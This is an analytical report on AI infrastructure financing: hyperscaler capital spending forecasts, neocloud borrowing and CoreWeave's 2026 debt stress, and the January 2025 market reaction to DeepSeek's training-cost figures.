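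Outside money can support the spending for some time, but the amount needed grows quickly. Suppose a company generates $100 billion in operating cash in a year and puts all of it into capital spending. If its operating cash then grows by 25% a year and its capital spending by 60%, it will need $35 billion from outside the next year and about $100 billion the year after. Neither growth rate is extreme by the standards of 2026.

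Spending can therefore fall without any drop in demand. Lenders could ask for higher interest, or shareholders could object to more new shares, while customers were still waiting for capacity. The effect on compute would be the same as if demand had fallen, but a forecaster would have less reason to doubt the value of the technology and more reason to expect spending to recover once revenue caught up. Financing limits neoclouds sooner than hyperscalers because neoclouds already borrow heavily.

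### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

None of the four companies had given a dollar figure for 2027 by October 2026, but all the early signs were of higher spending. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expected its spending to "increase significantly". S&P Global (2026) had reported the same direction for Alphabet in July, when the company's new guidance of $195–205 billion was well above the $187.8 billion analysts expected. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, about 37% more than in 2026.

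TrendForce, a market research firm, is more optimistic about a larger group that adds Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It expects these nine companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce now forecasts 60% growth for 2027, compared with 50% in its earlier forecast. Growth would still slow markedly from 106% in 2026, although spending would rise by more dollars than in 2026.

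Whether growth in compute would also slow depends on prices. If spending on AI chips rose by 60% and each dollar bought 49% more performance, as it has on average since 2023, the compute added would grow about 2.4-fold, close to the current pace. If more expensive components offset 20 percentage points of that improvement, it would grow about 2.1-fold. With Fitzgerald's 37% growth in spending and the full 49% improvement, it would grow about twofold. Compute additions would set a record in all three cases, but in the last two, the growth on which AI progress has depended would slow.

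UBS estimated in July that the hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. It still expected spending to rise in 2027, but thought the expected shortfall had raised the risk that AI spending would fall in 2028. Three of the four companies did have negative free cash flow in the third quarter, which makes the warning more credible.

A fall in capital spending in 2028 would affect new AI models mostly from 2029, given the usual delay. The fall would matter much less to someone who expects advanced AI by 2028 than to someone who expects it in the mid-2030s.

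### Unmet demand or overbuilding

The companies say they are spending so much because they can't keep up with demand. Their sales in the third quarter of 2026 support this. Azure and Google Cloud grew rapidly, and Amazon's cloud division grew 39%, its fastest rate in nearly five years. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up". Amazon expects to be short of capacity through 2027.

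Demand also seems to extend well beyond a few AI labs. Microsoft reported that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier model companies. That figure includes older products such as Microsoft 365, so it is a better guide to how easily Microsoft could survive losing a lab as a customer than to demand for AI chips.

Skeptics can point to contracts for future work, which look weaker than current sales. Microsoft's contracted future revenue grew 84% in the year to June, but only 25% without OpenAI. In the following quarter, its commercial bookings fell 12% from a year earlier, mainly because the earlier quarter included an unusually large Azure order. Its contracted future revenue was almost unchanged at $677 billion, so new contracts roughly replaced the ones it was fulfilling.

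Alphabet's contracted revenue was $462 billion in the first quarter, counting only its cloud division, and $567.7 billion in the third, counting the whole company. But Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google equal about a fifth of the third-quarter figure, and Google owns part of Anthropic. Another $16.8 billion comes from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake. If Anthropic's own customers cut back, that would weaken both current sales and one of the largest pieces of evidence for future demand.

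Spending has also grown much faster than revenue. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud revenue was $13 billion higher than a year earlier, while the whole company's capital spending was about $43 billion higher. Some gap is normal, because a data center costs most before it opens and then earns money for years. But those costs will reduce profits later through depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. Alphabet's depreciation rose 49% to $8.4 billion in the quarter, while its capital spending rose 114%, so current profits reflect only a small part of the cost of current construction.

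Meta uses most of its compute for its own products, so it has fewer outside sales to show that the spending is justified. When an analyst asked in April which signs would show that Meta was on track for a good return, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a very technical question" and said the company was watching whether it could build leading models and products. Meta's advertising business is growing quickly, but that doesn't show whether Meta needs all the data centers it is building.

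The evidence for unmet demand is much stronger for 2026. Customers are using capacity soon after it opens, and the companies are still paying higher memory prices to add more. They could still be overbuilding for 2028 and later, because no one can tell from today's shortage how many customers there will be by then. In early 2025, Microsoft expected its shortage to end and cut back too soon. The hyperscalers may be just as wrong in 2026 by committing to too much, but nothing in their guidance yet suggests that any of them thinks so.

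## How neoclouds borrow, and the CoreWeave debt stress of 2026

A hyperscaler that builds too many data centers can use income from its other businesses, such as search or online retail, to cover the loss. A neocloud has no such income, so it may have to stop building if its lenders lose confidence.

On one day in late November 2026, a CoreWeave bond yielded 18%, meaning that a buyer at that day's price would earn 18% a year if CoreWeave kept paying. The same day, news broke that banks were preparing a new loan to the company at 7% to 7.5%, according to *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026). The rates differed mostly because the bondholders and the banks would have different claims if CoreWeave failed.

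### From a signed contract to a loan

The financing usually starts with a customer that agrees to rent computing power for several years. Under a "take-or-pay" contract, once the neocloud delivers the capacity, the customer owes rent whether or not it uses it. Nscale has signed $103.4 billion of contracts, most of which depends on data centers that aren't running yet, according to Second Order's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026).

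The neocloud then sets up a separate company that holds the contract and the chips and borrows the money. CoreWeave mostly uses delayed-draw loans, which it draws in stages as it buys hardware. The chips are collateral, so lenders can seize them if the borrower doesn't pay. Once the chips are running, the rent covers operating costs, interest and part of the principal, so the debt shrinks as the chips age.

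In March 2026, CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion this way against contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). CoreWeave has a junk rating, meaning rating agencies see a substantial risk of default. But the loan got an investment-grade rating, the first for any loan secured by GPUs, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), which advised on it. That rating allows insurance companies that can hold only higher-quality debt to invest in the loan.

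The separate company also limits how far financial trouble can spread. Converge Digest describes the March loan as non-recourse, so if the chips and the contract bring in too little, the lenders have no claim on the rest of CoreWeave. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, by an investor who read the credit agreement, reports that trouble at the parent company triggers the lenders' protection against adverse changes only if it also harms the borrowing company.

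CoreWeave's parent company also sells unsecured bonds. These are not backed by particular chips or contracts, so bondholders depend on CoreWeave as a whole for repayment. The company repays the principal only when the bonds mature, usually by borrowing again.

The interest rate on the secured loans depends heavily on the customer. In May 2026, CoreWeave paid twice the margin for a loan tied to two large customers without investment-grade ratings, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave's New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*. In August, it paid an even higher margin for a loan of about five years whose customers had signed for only about three, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). For roughly the final two years of that loan, the lenders are relying on CoreWeave to find new customers for used chips.

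| Loan | Amount | Customers behind it | Margin over the benchmark rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | Meta | 2.25 points |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | Two large companies without investment-grade ratings | 4.5 points |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | Contracts averaging three years | 5.5 points |
| December 2026 | $4.35 billion | Meta | 3 points |

### When the rent no longer covers the loan

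Suppose a neocloud borrows $10 billion over five years to buy chips, and its contract leaves $2.9 billion a year after running costs. If it repays in equal annual payments, each one is

payment = loan × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−5)

where *r* is the interest rate.

| Interest rate | Annual payment | Left over each year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $2.44 billion | $0.46 billion |
| 9.625% | $2.61 billion | $0.29 billion |
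| 13.8% | $2.90 billion | Nothing |
| 16% | $3.05 billion | −$0.15 billion |

CoreWeave's June 2026 bonds paid 9.625%, and by November they yielded more than 16%. The project makes money if it borrows at the first rate but can't pay its debts at the second, even with the same customer, chips and rent. The higher rate applies only to new borrowing, so a neocloud that has already borrowed at a fixed 9.625% keeps that rate until it refinances.

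Late delivery can do as much harm as expensive credit. If the rent starts six months late and the contract still ends on the original date, the neocloud loses $1.45 billion, slightly more than it would have had left over from all five years at 9.625% interest. Lenders limit this risk by releasing money in stages. Second Order describes loans to Lambda, another neocloud, that pay out only as each data hall switches on.

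A fall in chip rental prices matters most when a contract ends before the loan does. Say a neocloud borrows $10 billion, and its customer pays $3.5 billion a year, of which $0.6 billion goes on running costs. If the customer leaves after three years, the neocloud still owes about $4.6 billion. Its running costs don't fall with the rent, so if the next customer pays 9% less, the neocloud can no longer make its loan payments. A customer that goes bankrupt in the first year causes the same problem while the neocloud still owes nearly all of the $10 billion.

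Rental prices also determine what the collateral is worth, because a lender who seizes chips has to rent them out or sell them to somebody who will. The 50% rise in H100 rents between December 2025 and July 2026 made loans against those chips safer. But lenders can't count on rents staying this high for five years, because they could fall if a new generation of chips arrives or if many owners try to rent out old chips at once.

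### CoreWeave's run of borrowing

Doubts about CoreWeave's customers go back at least to March 2025, when the Financial Times reported that Microsoft, then CoreWeave's largest customer, had moved away from some agreements. CoreWeave replied that it had seen no contract cancellations, according to Babu and Lamba. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft broke no contract but declined to extend existing agreements or sign new ones.

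Other customers more than made up for whatever Microsoft dropped. By November 2025, contracts with Meta, OpenAI and the French startup Poolside had nearly doubled CoreWeave's backlog, its expected revenue from signed contracts, to $55.6 billion in a single quarter, according to Fortune (2025). CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year in the same announcement. Since orders were growing, the cause was probably trouble delivering rather than weak demand.

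Lenders had a first scare in late 2025, but it passed. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reported that Applied Digital, a landlord that was building a data center for CoreWeave, had to pay 10% to borrow in November 2025 but only 7% by June 2026.

CoreWeave used the better market mood to borrow more. On 9 April 2026, days after the $8.5 billion loan, Meta added $21 billion to an earlier $14 billion contract with CoreWeave, according to The Information. CoreWeave then began selling $1.25 billion of junk bonds and $3 billion of convertible debt, which holders can exchange for shares, and soon raised the total by $1 billion. The next week it sold another $1 billion of bonds without holding the usual investor meetings.

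CoreWeave's debt had reached $35.6 billion by the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026) reports about $46.9 billion at the end of September, based on the company's balance sheet. Other counts range from $42.7 billion to more than $51 billion, and the highest includes other obligations.

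### October to December 2026

The second scare, much worse than the first, began around 7 October with a worldwide sell-off in AI shares and bonds. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% in the month, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). The price of insuring its debt kept climbing until late November.

Lenders insure debt through credit default swaps. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. According to S&P Global analyst Gavan Nolan, a fee of 10% or more of the insured debt is generally a sign of distress (cited in Owen, 2026, *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt*).

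| Date | Yield on the June bonds | Yearly cost of default insurance |
|---|---|---|
| June | 9.675% at issue | Less than half the early-December level |
| Mid-October | About 15% | 11% to 12% |
| 5–6 November | Over 16% | 12.9% at the peak |
| Last week of November | About 18% at the lowest price | 15.3% at the peak |
| 3 December | About 15% | More than 2 points lower over the week |

News reports turned the November record into a default probability of more than 70% over five years. The calculation behind such figures is roughly

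yearly default rate ≈ insurance price ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

Traders commonly assume that lenders would lose 60% of what they are owed in a default. Dividing 15.3% by 0.6 gives a default rate of about 26% a year. Because that rate applies continuously until a default, CoreWeave's chance of defaulting is about 23% within one year and 72% within five. If lenders would lose 80%, the five-year chance falls to about 62%. 东方财富网's *AI债务风险骤升* (2026) also notes that the true probability is usually well below such estimates, because sellers of insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

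CoreWeave's third-quarter results, published on 10 November, were good by most measures. Revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion, and the company raised its forecast for the year to $13–13.3 billion. Its net loss grew to $709 million because interest cost $846 million, about four times its operating income of $207 million. But interest was about 23% of revenue, almost exactly the same share as a year earlier.

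CoreWeave's cash needs had changed. Its free cash flow for the quarter was minus $7.5 billion. Customers had paid it $2.1 billion in advance, more than its operating cash flow (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). CoreWeave expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the next three months. It also said it wouldn't sell more unsecured parent-company debt through 2027 at current yields.

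The results lifted the shares by more than 7% in after-hours trading, but two weeks later the bonds hit new lows. The pressure eased in early December, when CoreWeave completed the loan that banks had been preparing. Investors placed more than $10 billion in orders for the $4.35 billion loan, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). CoreWeave will use the money to buy Nvidia chips for Meta's use at a data center in Dalton, Georgia.

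Meta's contracts and Nvidia's chips secured both this loan and the one in March, and the margin rose by only 0.75 percentage points between them. The yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, by contrast, had risen by more than 5 percentage points since June. Lenders still trusted Meta to pay and the chips to hold enough value, but had much less confidence in CoreWeave itself.

CoreWeave can probably keep building under these conditions, though with less freedom. Analysts expect it to spend about $46 billion in 2027 and use more than $27 billion of cash, 金融界 reports. The company plans less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt through 2027, and its program to sell up to 35 million new shares would raise about $1.9 billion at the early-December price. Most of the rest would have to come from loans against contracts and from prepayments, so its growth now depends on signing customers whom lenders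 trust.

### Trouble at other borrowers

Smaller neoclouds had similar trouble raising money in October. Elice, which investors often call South Korea's CoreWeave, sold its shares at the top of the planned price range and received orders for almost 400 times as many shares as it offered. The shares fell more than 32% on their first day of trading, and CoreWeave's bonds also fell (Burns, 2026, *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*).

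That reaction probably had more to do with nervous investors than with Elice. The company had set its price on 6 October, the day before the worldwide sell-off, so its first day of trading reflected two weeks of market declines at once. During those two weeks, CoreWeave's shares lost 25% in a single week. Firmus, an Australian neocloud, abandoned its listing within three days of starting to market it, and it owed up to $550 million in chip prepayments by December.

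Nebius was in a stronger position but also had to borrow short-term. In August it had borrowed $5.75 billion through convertible notes that mature in 2030 and 2034. In October it took a $3.5 billion bridge loan from Citi, meant to cover it until it could borrow for longer. The loan lasts 364 days and gets more expensive every 90 days. Second Order says junk-bond investors were waiting for the American elections in November. If they are still reluctant to lend when the loan comes due in autumn 2027, Nebius will have to find $3.5 billion some other way.

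Oracle isn't a neocloud, but it has borrowed tens of billions of dollars to build for OpenAI and others, and it has lower credit ratings than Microsoft or Alphabet. The cost of insuring its debt reached a record 3.56% a year on 24 November. By the same rough calculation as before, that implies about a one-in-four chance of default within five years.

The Oracle figure is even less reliable than CoreWeave's as a measure of default risk. Since late 2025, traders have used insurance on Oracle's debt to protect against a general AI crash or to bet on one, according to Bloomberg's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025). The price of that insurance can therefore rise without bad news about Oracle. For example, Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) reported that the price hit an earlier record in July 2026 as traders worried that cheap, open Chinese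 models would make renting out computing power less profitable.

### Weak demand, poor delivery, too much debt or politics

Weak demand would be the most important explanation for a forecaster, but it has the least evidence. In August, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, described the company's near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). Its backlog then rose from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in three months. Since it also earned $3.66 billion of revenue in that time, it must have added more than $30 billion of new business shortly before lenders became more cautious.

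Like the hyperscalers' contracts, this backlog is worth only what the customers can pay. Management argued in October that it could cover the company's debts, but EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) notes that part of the backlog depends on CoreWeave having the capacity and delivering the service.

Microsoft gave lenders a better reason to worry about demand for neoclouds in particular. Reuters' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity* (2026) reports that Microsoft is reassessing billions of dollars of cloud partnerships. It had already let its Oracle rental lapse and left Nscale's delayed site at Loughton. Microsoft began renting from neoclouds because its own data centers were full. As it opens new ones, it has less need to rent capacity at prices that include another company's profit.

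If that is what the review is about, Microsoft would be moving the same work to its own chips, and total compute would hardly change. A neocloud would still lose as much as if the demand had vanished. Neoclouds are most useful to hyperscalers during a shortage, so a neocloud can lose its best customers when the shortage ends, even if AI use is still growing fast.

Delivery problems explain CoreWeave's troubles in late 2025 better than those in late 2026. By the third quarter of 2026 it was beating its revenue forecasts. It expects to end the year with more than 1.85 gigawatts of active power, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). That is over twice as much as a year earlier. Delivery remains a risk for the whole industry. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, said that investors were still willing to finance projects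 further from completion but wanted more compensation, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026).

Politics probably added to the stress but did not start it. On 3 November, Democrats won control of Congress and the governorships of Ohio, Texas and Georgia, which have much of the planned data-center capacity. Two days later, the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt passed its October peak. *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoria could affect 45% of planned American capacity.

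But the yield on CoreWeave's June bonds had already reached about 15% in mid-October, more than two weeks before the vote. A month after the vote, investors ordered more than twice as much of the new loan as CoreWeave was selling, even though the data center was in Georgia. A moratorium could help neoclouds that own running data centers, since scarcer capacity would raise rents. It would most hurt companies that have signed contracts for buildings they haven't started.

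The remaining explanation, debt, fits the evidence best. Credit had become more expensive for all weak borrowers. The average junk bond yielded 8.41% in mid-October, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). But CoreWeave had already paid more than that in June, so most of the rise to 15% came from lenders' opinion of CoreWeave or of neoclouds generally. The company had added $11 billion of debt in three months and needed far more.

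George Schultze, who invests in distressed companies, told Burns that CoreWeave was "Exhibit One" for an overleveraged balance sheet and would need to raise money from shareholders. Luke Yang, an analyst at Morningstar, was less worried about the debt. He thought CoreWeave had borrowed so much because debt was cheaper than selling shares, and that shares and convertible notes were the natural choice now that debt was expensive. Neither blamed CoreWeave's debt stress on a lack of customers.

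At least part of the November rise in the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt came from a general rush to sell anything connected with AI borrowing. In the week that price hit its record, Nvidia's board brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive after his brief departure, and S&P Global warned that it might lower Nvidia's credit rating because of how the company was run. The price of insuring the debt of Nvidia, Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX also reached records.

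### What happens to the chips if a neocloud fails

A bankrupt neocloud's chips would most likely keep running, because whoever controlled them would earn more by renting them out than by switching them off, regardless of the old debt. In the invented example, the chips bring in $3.5 billion a year and cost $0.6 billion to run, so they would still cover their running costs if rents fell by 80%.

A new owner might also need much less income than the old one. If it bought the chips for $5 billion, half their original price, and borrowed the full amount at 16%, it would owe $1.53 billion a year. The same contract would easily cover those payments, though it couldn't support the first owner's $10 billion of debt at that rate. Shareholders and unsecured bondholders would bear most of the loss. Customers who had prepaid for capacity that never arrived might also lose money, which makes the $9 billion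 of prepayments CoreWeave expects somewhat risky for them.

This is roughly what happened to fiber-optic cables after the telecom crash of the early 2000s. Chips lose value faster than cables, so a long court case would waste more of their value. A sudden failure could also interrupt service for days or weeks if the operator stopped paying its power suppliers and landlords.

Only the compute that a neocloud hasn't built yet could be lost. CoreWeave expects to spend $37–39 billion in 2026, about 5% of the combined spending of CoreWeave and the four hyperscalers. If CoreWeave stopped buying chips, Nvidia could sell many of them to other companies that are short of capacity, but half-finished buildings might stand idle for months.

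A collapse of lending to all neoclouds would matter more. If they buy a quarter of the world's new AI chips, have to halve their purchases, and nobody else buys the chips they give up, the world would add 12.5% less compute each year. Total compute would then run less than two months behind its previous path if it grows 2.5-fold a year, or about four months behind if it grows only 1.5-fold. The effect on frontier models could be somewhat larger at first, because OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all rent from CoreWeave and would have to find replacements in a tight market.

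### How the trouble could still spread

Neoclouds share many of their lenders. Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG arranged CoreWeave's Meta-backed loans in both March and December. Much of the other money comes from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system and the public bond market. The investment firm Carlyle estimates that they could finance about $1 trillion of AI infrastructure, and has urged lenders to limit how much they put into it before the boom goes further. A fund that loses heavily on one neocloud may refuse to lend to another, even one with a sound contract.

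Landlords such as Applied Digital are exposed too, because they have borrowed to build for CoreWeave and need its rent to repay their lenders. Stronger companies also back the leases of weaker ones. Google guarantees leases for the neocloud Fluidstack, and TensorWave, which rents out AMD's chips, relies on AMD's credit for a $6.5 billion lease in Texas. These guarantees protect landlords but move part of the risk to companies that are considered safe.

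A default by a large shared tenant could do the most damage. OpenAI rents from CoreWeave, Oracle, Microsoft and several others, so if it couldn't pay, all their contracts with it would lose value at once. Lenders would seize chips from several operators and try to rent them out at the same time, which would push down rents and weaken the collateral for every other chip-backed loan. Borrowing through separate companies with non-recourse loans offers little protection, because it shields the contracts from a neocloud's problems but not from a tenant's failure to pay.

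None of this had happened by early December 2026. Hyperscalers could still borrow heavily. Goldman Sachs counted five AI bond deals worth $67 billion in the week or so after 29 October, while CoreWeave's bonds were falling. Lenders were also still financing neoclouds when a customer like Meta backed the loan. A failed sale of that kind of loan would be a much stronger warning for the supply of compute than another fall in CoreWeave's unsecured bonds.

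## The DeepSeek market shock of January 2025

In January 2025, investors sold shares across the AI supply chain because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, seemed to have found a way to develop AI with far fewer chips. Nvidia lost $593 billion of market value on Monday 27 January (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*). That was more than double the previous record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, which Nvidia had set in September 2024.

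Companies that supply data centers with chips, power and equipment lost the most, while the buyers of those chips did much better. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Meta and Amazon rose, and Morningstar's *AI Stock Rout* reports that Apple did too.

| Company | Role | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Data-center equipment | −29.9% |
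| Vistra | Electricity | −28.3% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −17.0% |
| Oracle | Cloud, Stargate partner | −13.8% |
| SoftBank | Investor, Stargate partner | −8.3% |
| Alphabet | Hyperscaler | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Hyperscaler | +0.2% |
| Meta | Hyperscaler | +1.9% |
| Apple | Phones and computers | +3.3% |

### Why the fall came a week late

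DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024, along with the training cost that later alarmed investors. On 20 January, it released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Two days later, AI shares rose sharply on the announcement of Stargate. For most of that week, investors either hadn't noticed DeepSeek or weren't worried about it.

Most investors probably noticed DeepSeek when its app became popular. More than a million people downloaded it over the weekend, according to Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, and by Monday it had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store. That Saturday, the analyst Jeffrey Emanuel also posted a 12,000-word case for betting against Nvidia, which Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) calls "instantly famous". Investors couldn't act on any of this until the markets opened.

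*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of posts on a social network, also dates the peak of public attention to 27 January. This is weaker support than it looks, because the crash put DeepSeek in the headlines.

Understanding AI suggests that traders may have been reacting to tariffs instead. Later that Monday, President Trump announced plans for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, and somebody may have tipped off traders beforehand. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, fell 12% that day, and neither company's shares dropped again after the announcement. The newsletter admits that it can't prove this explanation. Tariffs also don't easily explain why Apple, which relies on TSMC too, gained 3.3%, or why power companies lost more than Nvidia when they had no obvious reason to be hurt more by a tariff on chips. Tariffs may have added to the fall,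 but DeepSeek explains the overall pattern better.

### Where the $5.6 million figure comes from

The cost that investors found so alarming comes from a small table in DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The calculation is

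training cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final adjustments | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumption, since DeepSeek was using its own cluster. At $3 an hour, the same training would have cost $8.4 million.

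The report states that the total covers only the official training run. The total excludes earlier research, "ablation" experiments (which change or remove one part of a design to test its effect), salaries and the cost of owning a cluster. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. The 2,048 chips used for V3 would have been about 4% of that stock and, at that price, would have cost about $41 million to buy.

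Much of the public discussion compared the cost of this one training run with the entire budgets of American companies. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth went to the final training of released models. Epoch AI found that final training was also a minority of research compute at the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai.

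DeepSeek's reported cost for the single run is plausible, though some people suspected the company of understating even that. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens requires about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek's cluster could do this in 55 days at 23% of its theoretical speed, which makes the reported cost, if anything, high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Both checks rely on DeepSeek's statement of how much text it used, which outsiders can't verify.

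### How V3 saved compute, and what R1 added

V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many small networks, only a few of which process any given token. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which cuts the arithmetic per token about 18-fold. DeepSeek also did most of the calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Because the experts are spread over many chips, the chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating, so DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets them do both at once. Another technique compresses the model's stored record of earlier text, which mainly makes V3 cheaper to run.

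R1 started from V3 and added reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the model wrote 16 answers to each problem in mathematics, coding or science. Training then raised the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. An early version trained only this way improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, about the same as OpenAI's o1.

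DeepSeek later reported that this extra training took 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000. Epoch AI had estimated the cost at around $1 million in January 2025. The $5.6 million that many people associated with R1 was therefore the cost of the older V3.

Reinforcement learning also made the model's answers much longer, often thousands of tokens. R1 was cheap to train, but this kind of model needs more computation per question.

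### From cheaper models to fewer chips

The investors' reasoning had several premises:

1. DeepSeek matched the best American models with far less compute.
2. Other labs can copy its methods, so good models in general will need less compute.
3. The labs will keep the savings instead of spending them on better models or wider use.
4. They will therefore buy fewer chips, and need fewer data centers and less electricity.

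DeepSeek's saving looks more impressive against some models than others. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, and was no better. But the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was already falling quickly. Three estimates compared in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* imply that it halves every six to eight months. At that rate, an 11-fold saving would take 1.7 to 2.3 years. Llama 3.1 had come out only five months before V3, so on this comparison DeepSeek was well ahead of the trend.

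But Llama lacked several techniques that other labs already used. Amodei compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months earlier. He thought costs normally fell about fourfold a year and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the best American models, so it should have cost about eight times less than Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost 5.4 times less, a smaller drop than the trend implied. Amodei runs a competitor and gave no exact figure, so his comparison deserves some caution. SemiAnalysis similarly noted that V3 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on several tests, but GPT-4o was already seven months old.

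Even when compared with Llama, DeepSeek was at most about two years ahead of a trend that forecasts of chip demand should already have included. That would be a large but one-time gain.

The second premise is well supported. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, and Epoch AI expected the main ones to work in much larger models. This gave American labs a reason to train larger models, because each dollar of compute would achieve more.

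The argument fails at its third premise. Amodei gave an example in which a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. If training becomes ten times cheaper, a lab that had planned to spend $100 million can get the same model for $10 million, or spend the full amount on a much better one. Amodei said labs consistently chose the better model because more capable systems were worth so much more. Epoch AI's figures support him, showing that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms steadily became more efficient. Nadella made a related argument by invoking the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource raises total use of it.

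Epoch AI also explained that the investors would be right if AI were nearly a finished product and most people who wanted a chatbot already had one, because greater efficiency would then mainly reduce costs. The third premise therefore assumes that better models wouldn't be worth much more than those of January 2025.

DeepSeek wanted more chips, even though it had supposedly shown how to manage with fewer. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*.

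### What happened to spending and to Nvidia

The day after the fall, Colello (2025) doubted in *Nvidia*, a Morningstar analysis, that the leading cloud companies would pause their plans. None of the four hyperscalers did so in response to DeepSeek. Meta kept the spending range it had announced just before the fall. Alphabet and Amazon gave their 2025 guidance in early February, after they had had time to study DeepSeek's results, and both planned large increases. Microsoft kept its $80 billion plan.

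Microsoft had begun to pull back from leasing months before DeepSeek released V3. The reports of Microsoft's cancelled leases appeared less than four weeks after the market fall, but that timing does not show that DeepSeek caused the cancellations.

The fall could also have reduced compute directly by making it harder for companies to raise money. This mattered little to the hyperscalers, which at the time paid for most of their data centers out of their own income. Oracle and SoftBank were more exposed because six days earlier they had promised to help build Stargate. Even so, Oracle had the first Stargate site, in Abilene, running by September.

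Nvidia's shares began to recover the next day. A year later they were 58% above their price after the fall, according to Reinicke's *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*. That put them about 31% above their price before the fall. At that point, analysts expected the four hyperscalers to spend about $475 billion in 2026. By October, the companies expected to spend more than $720 billion.

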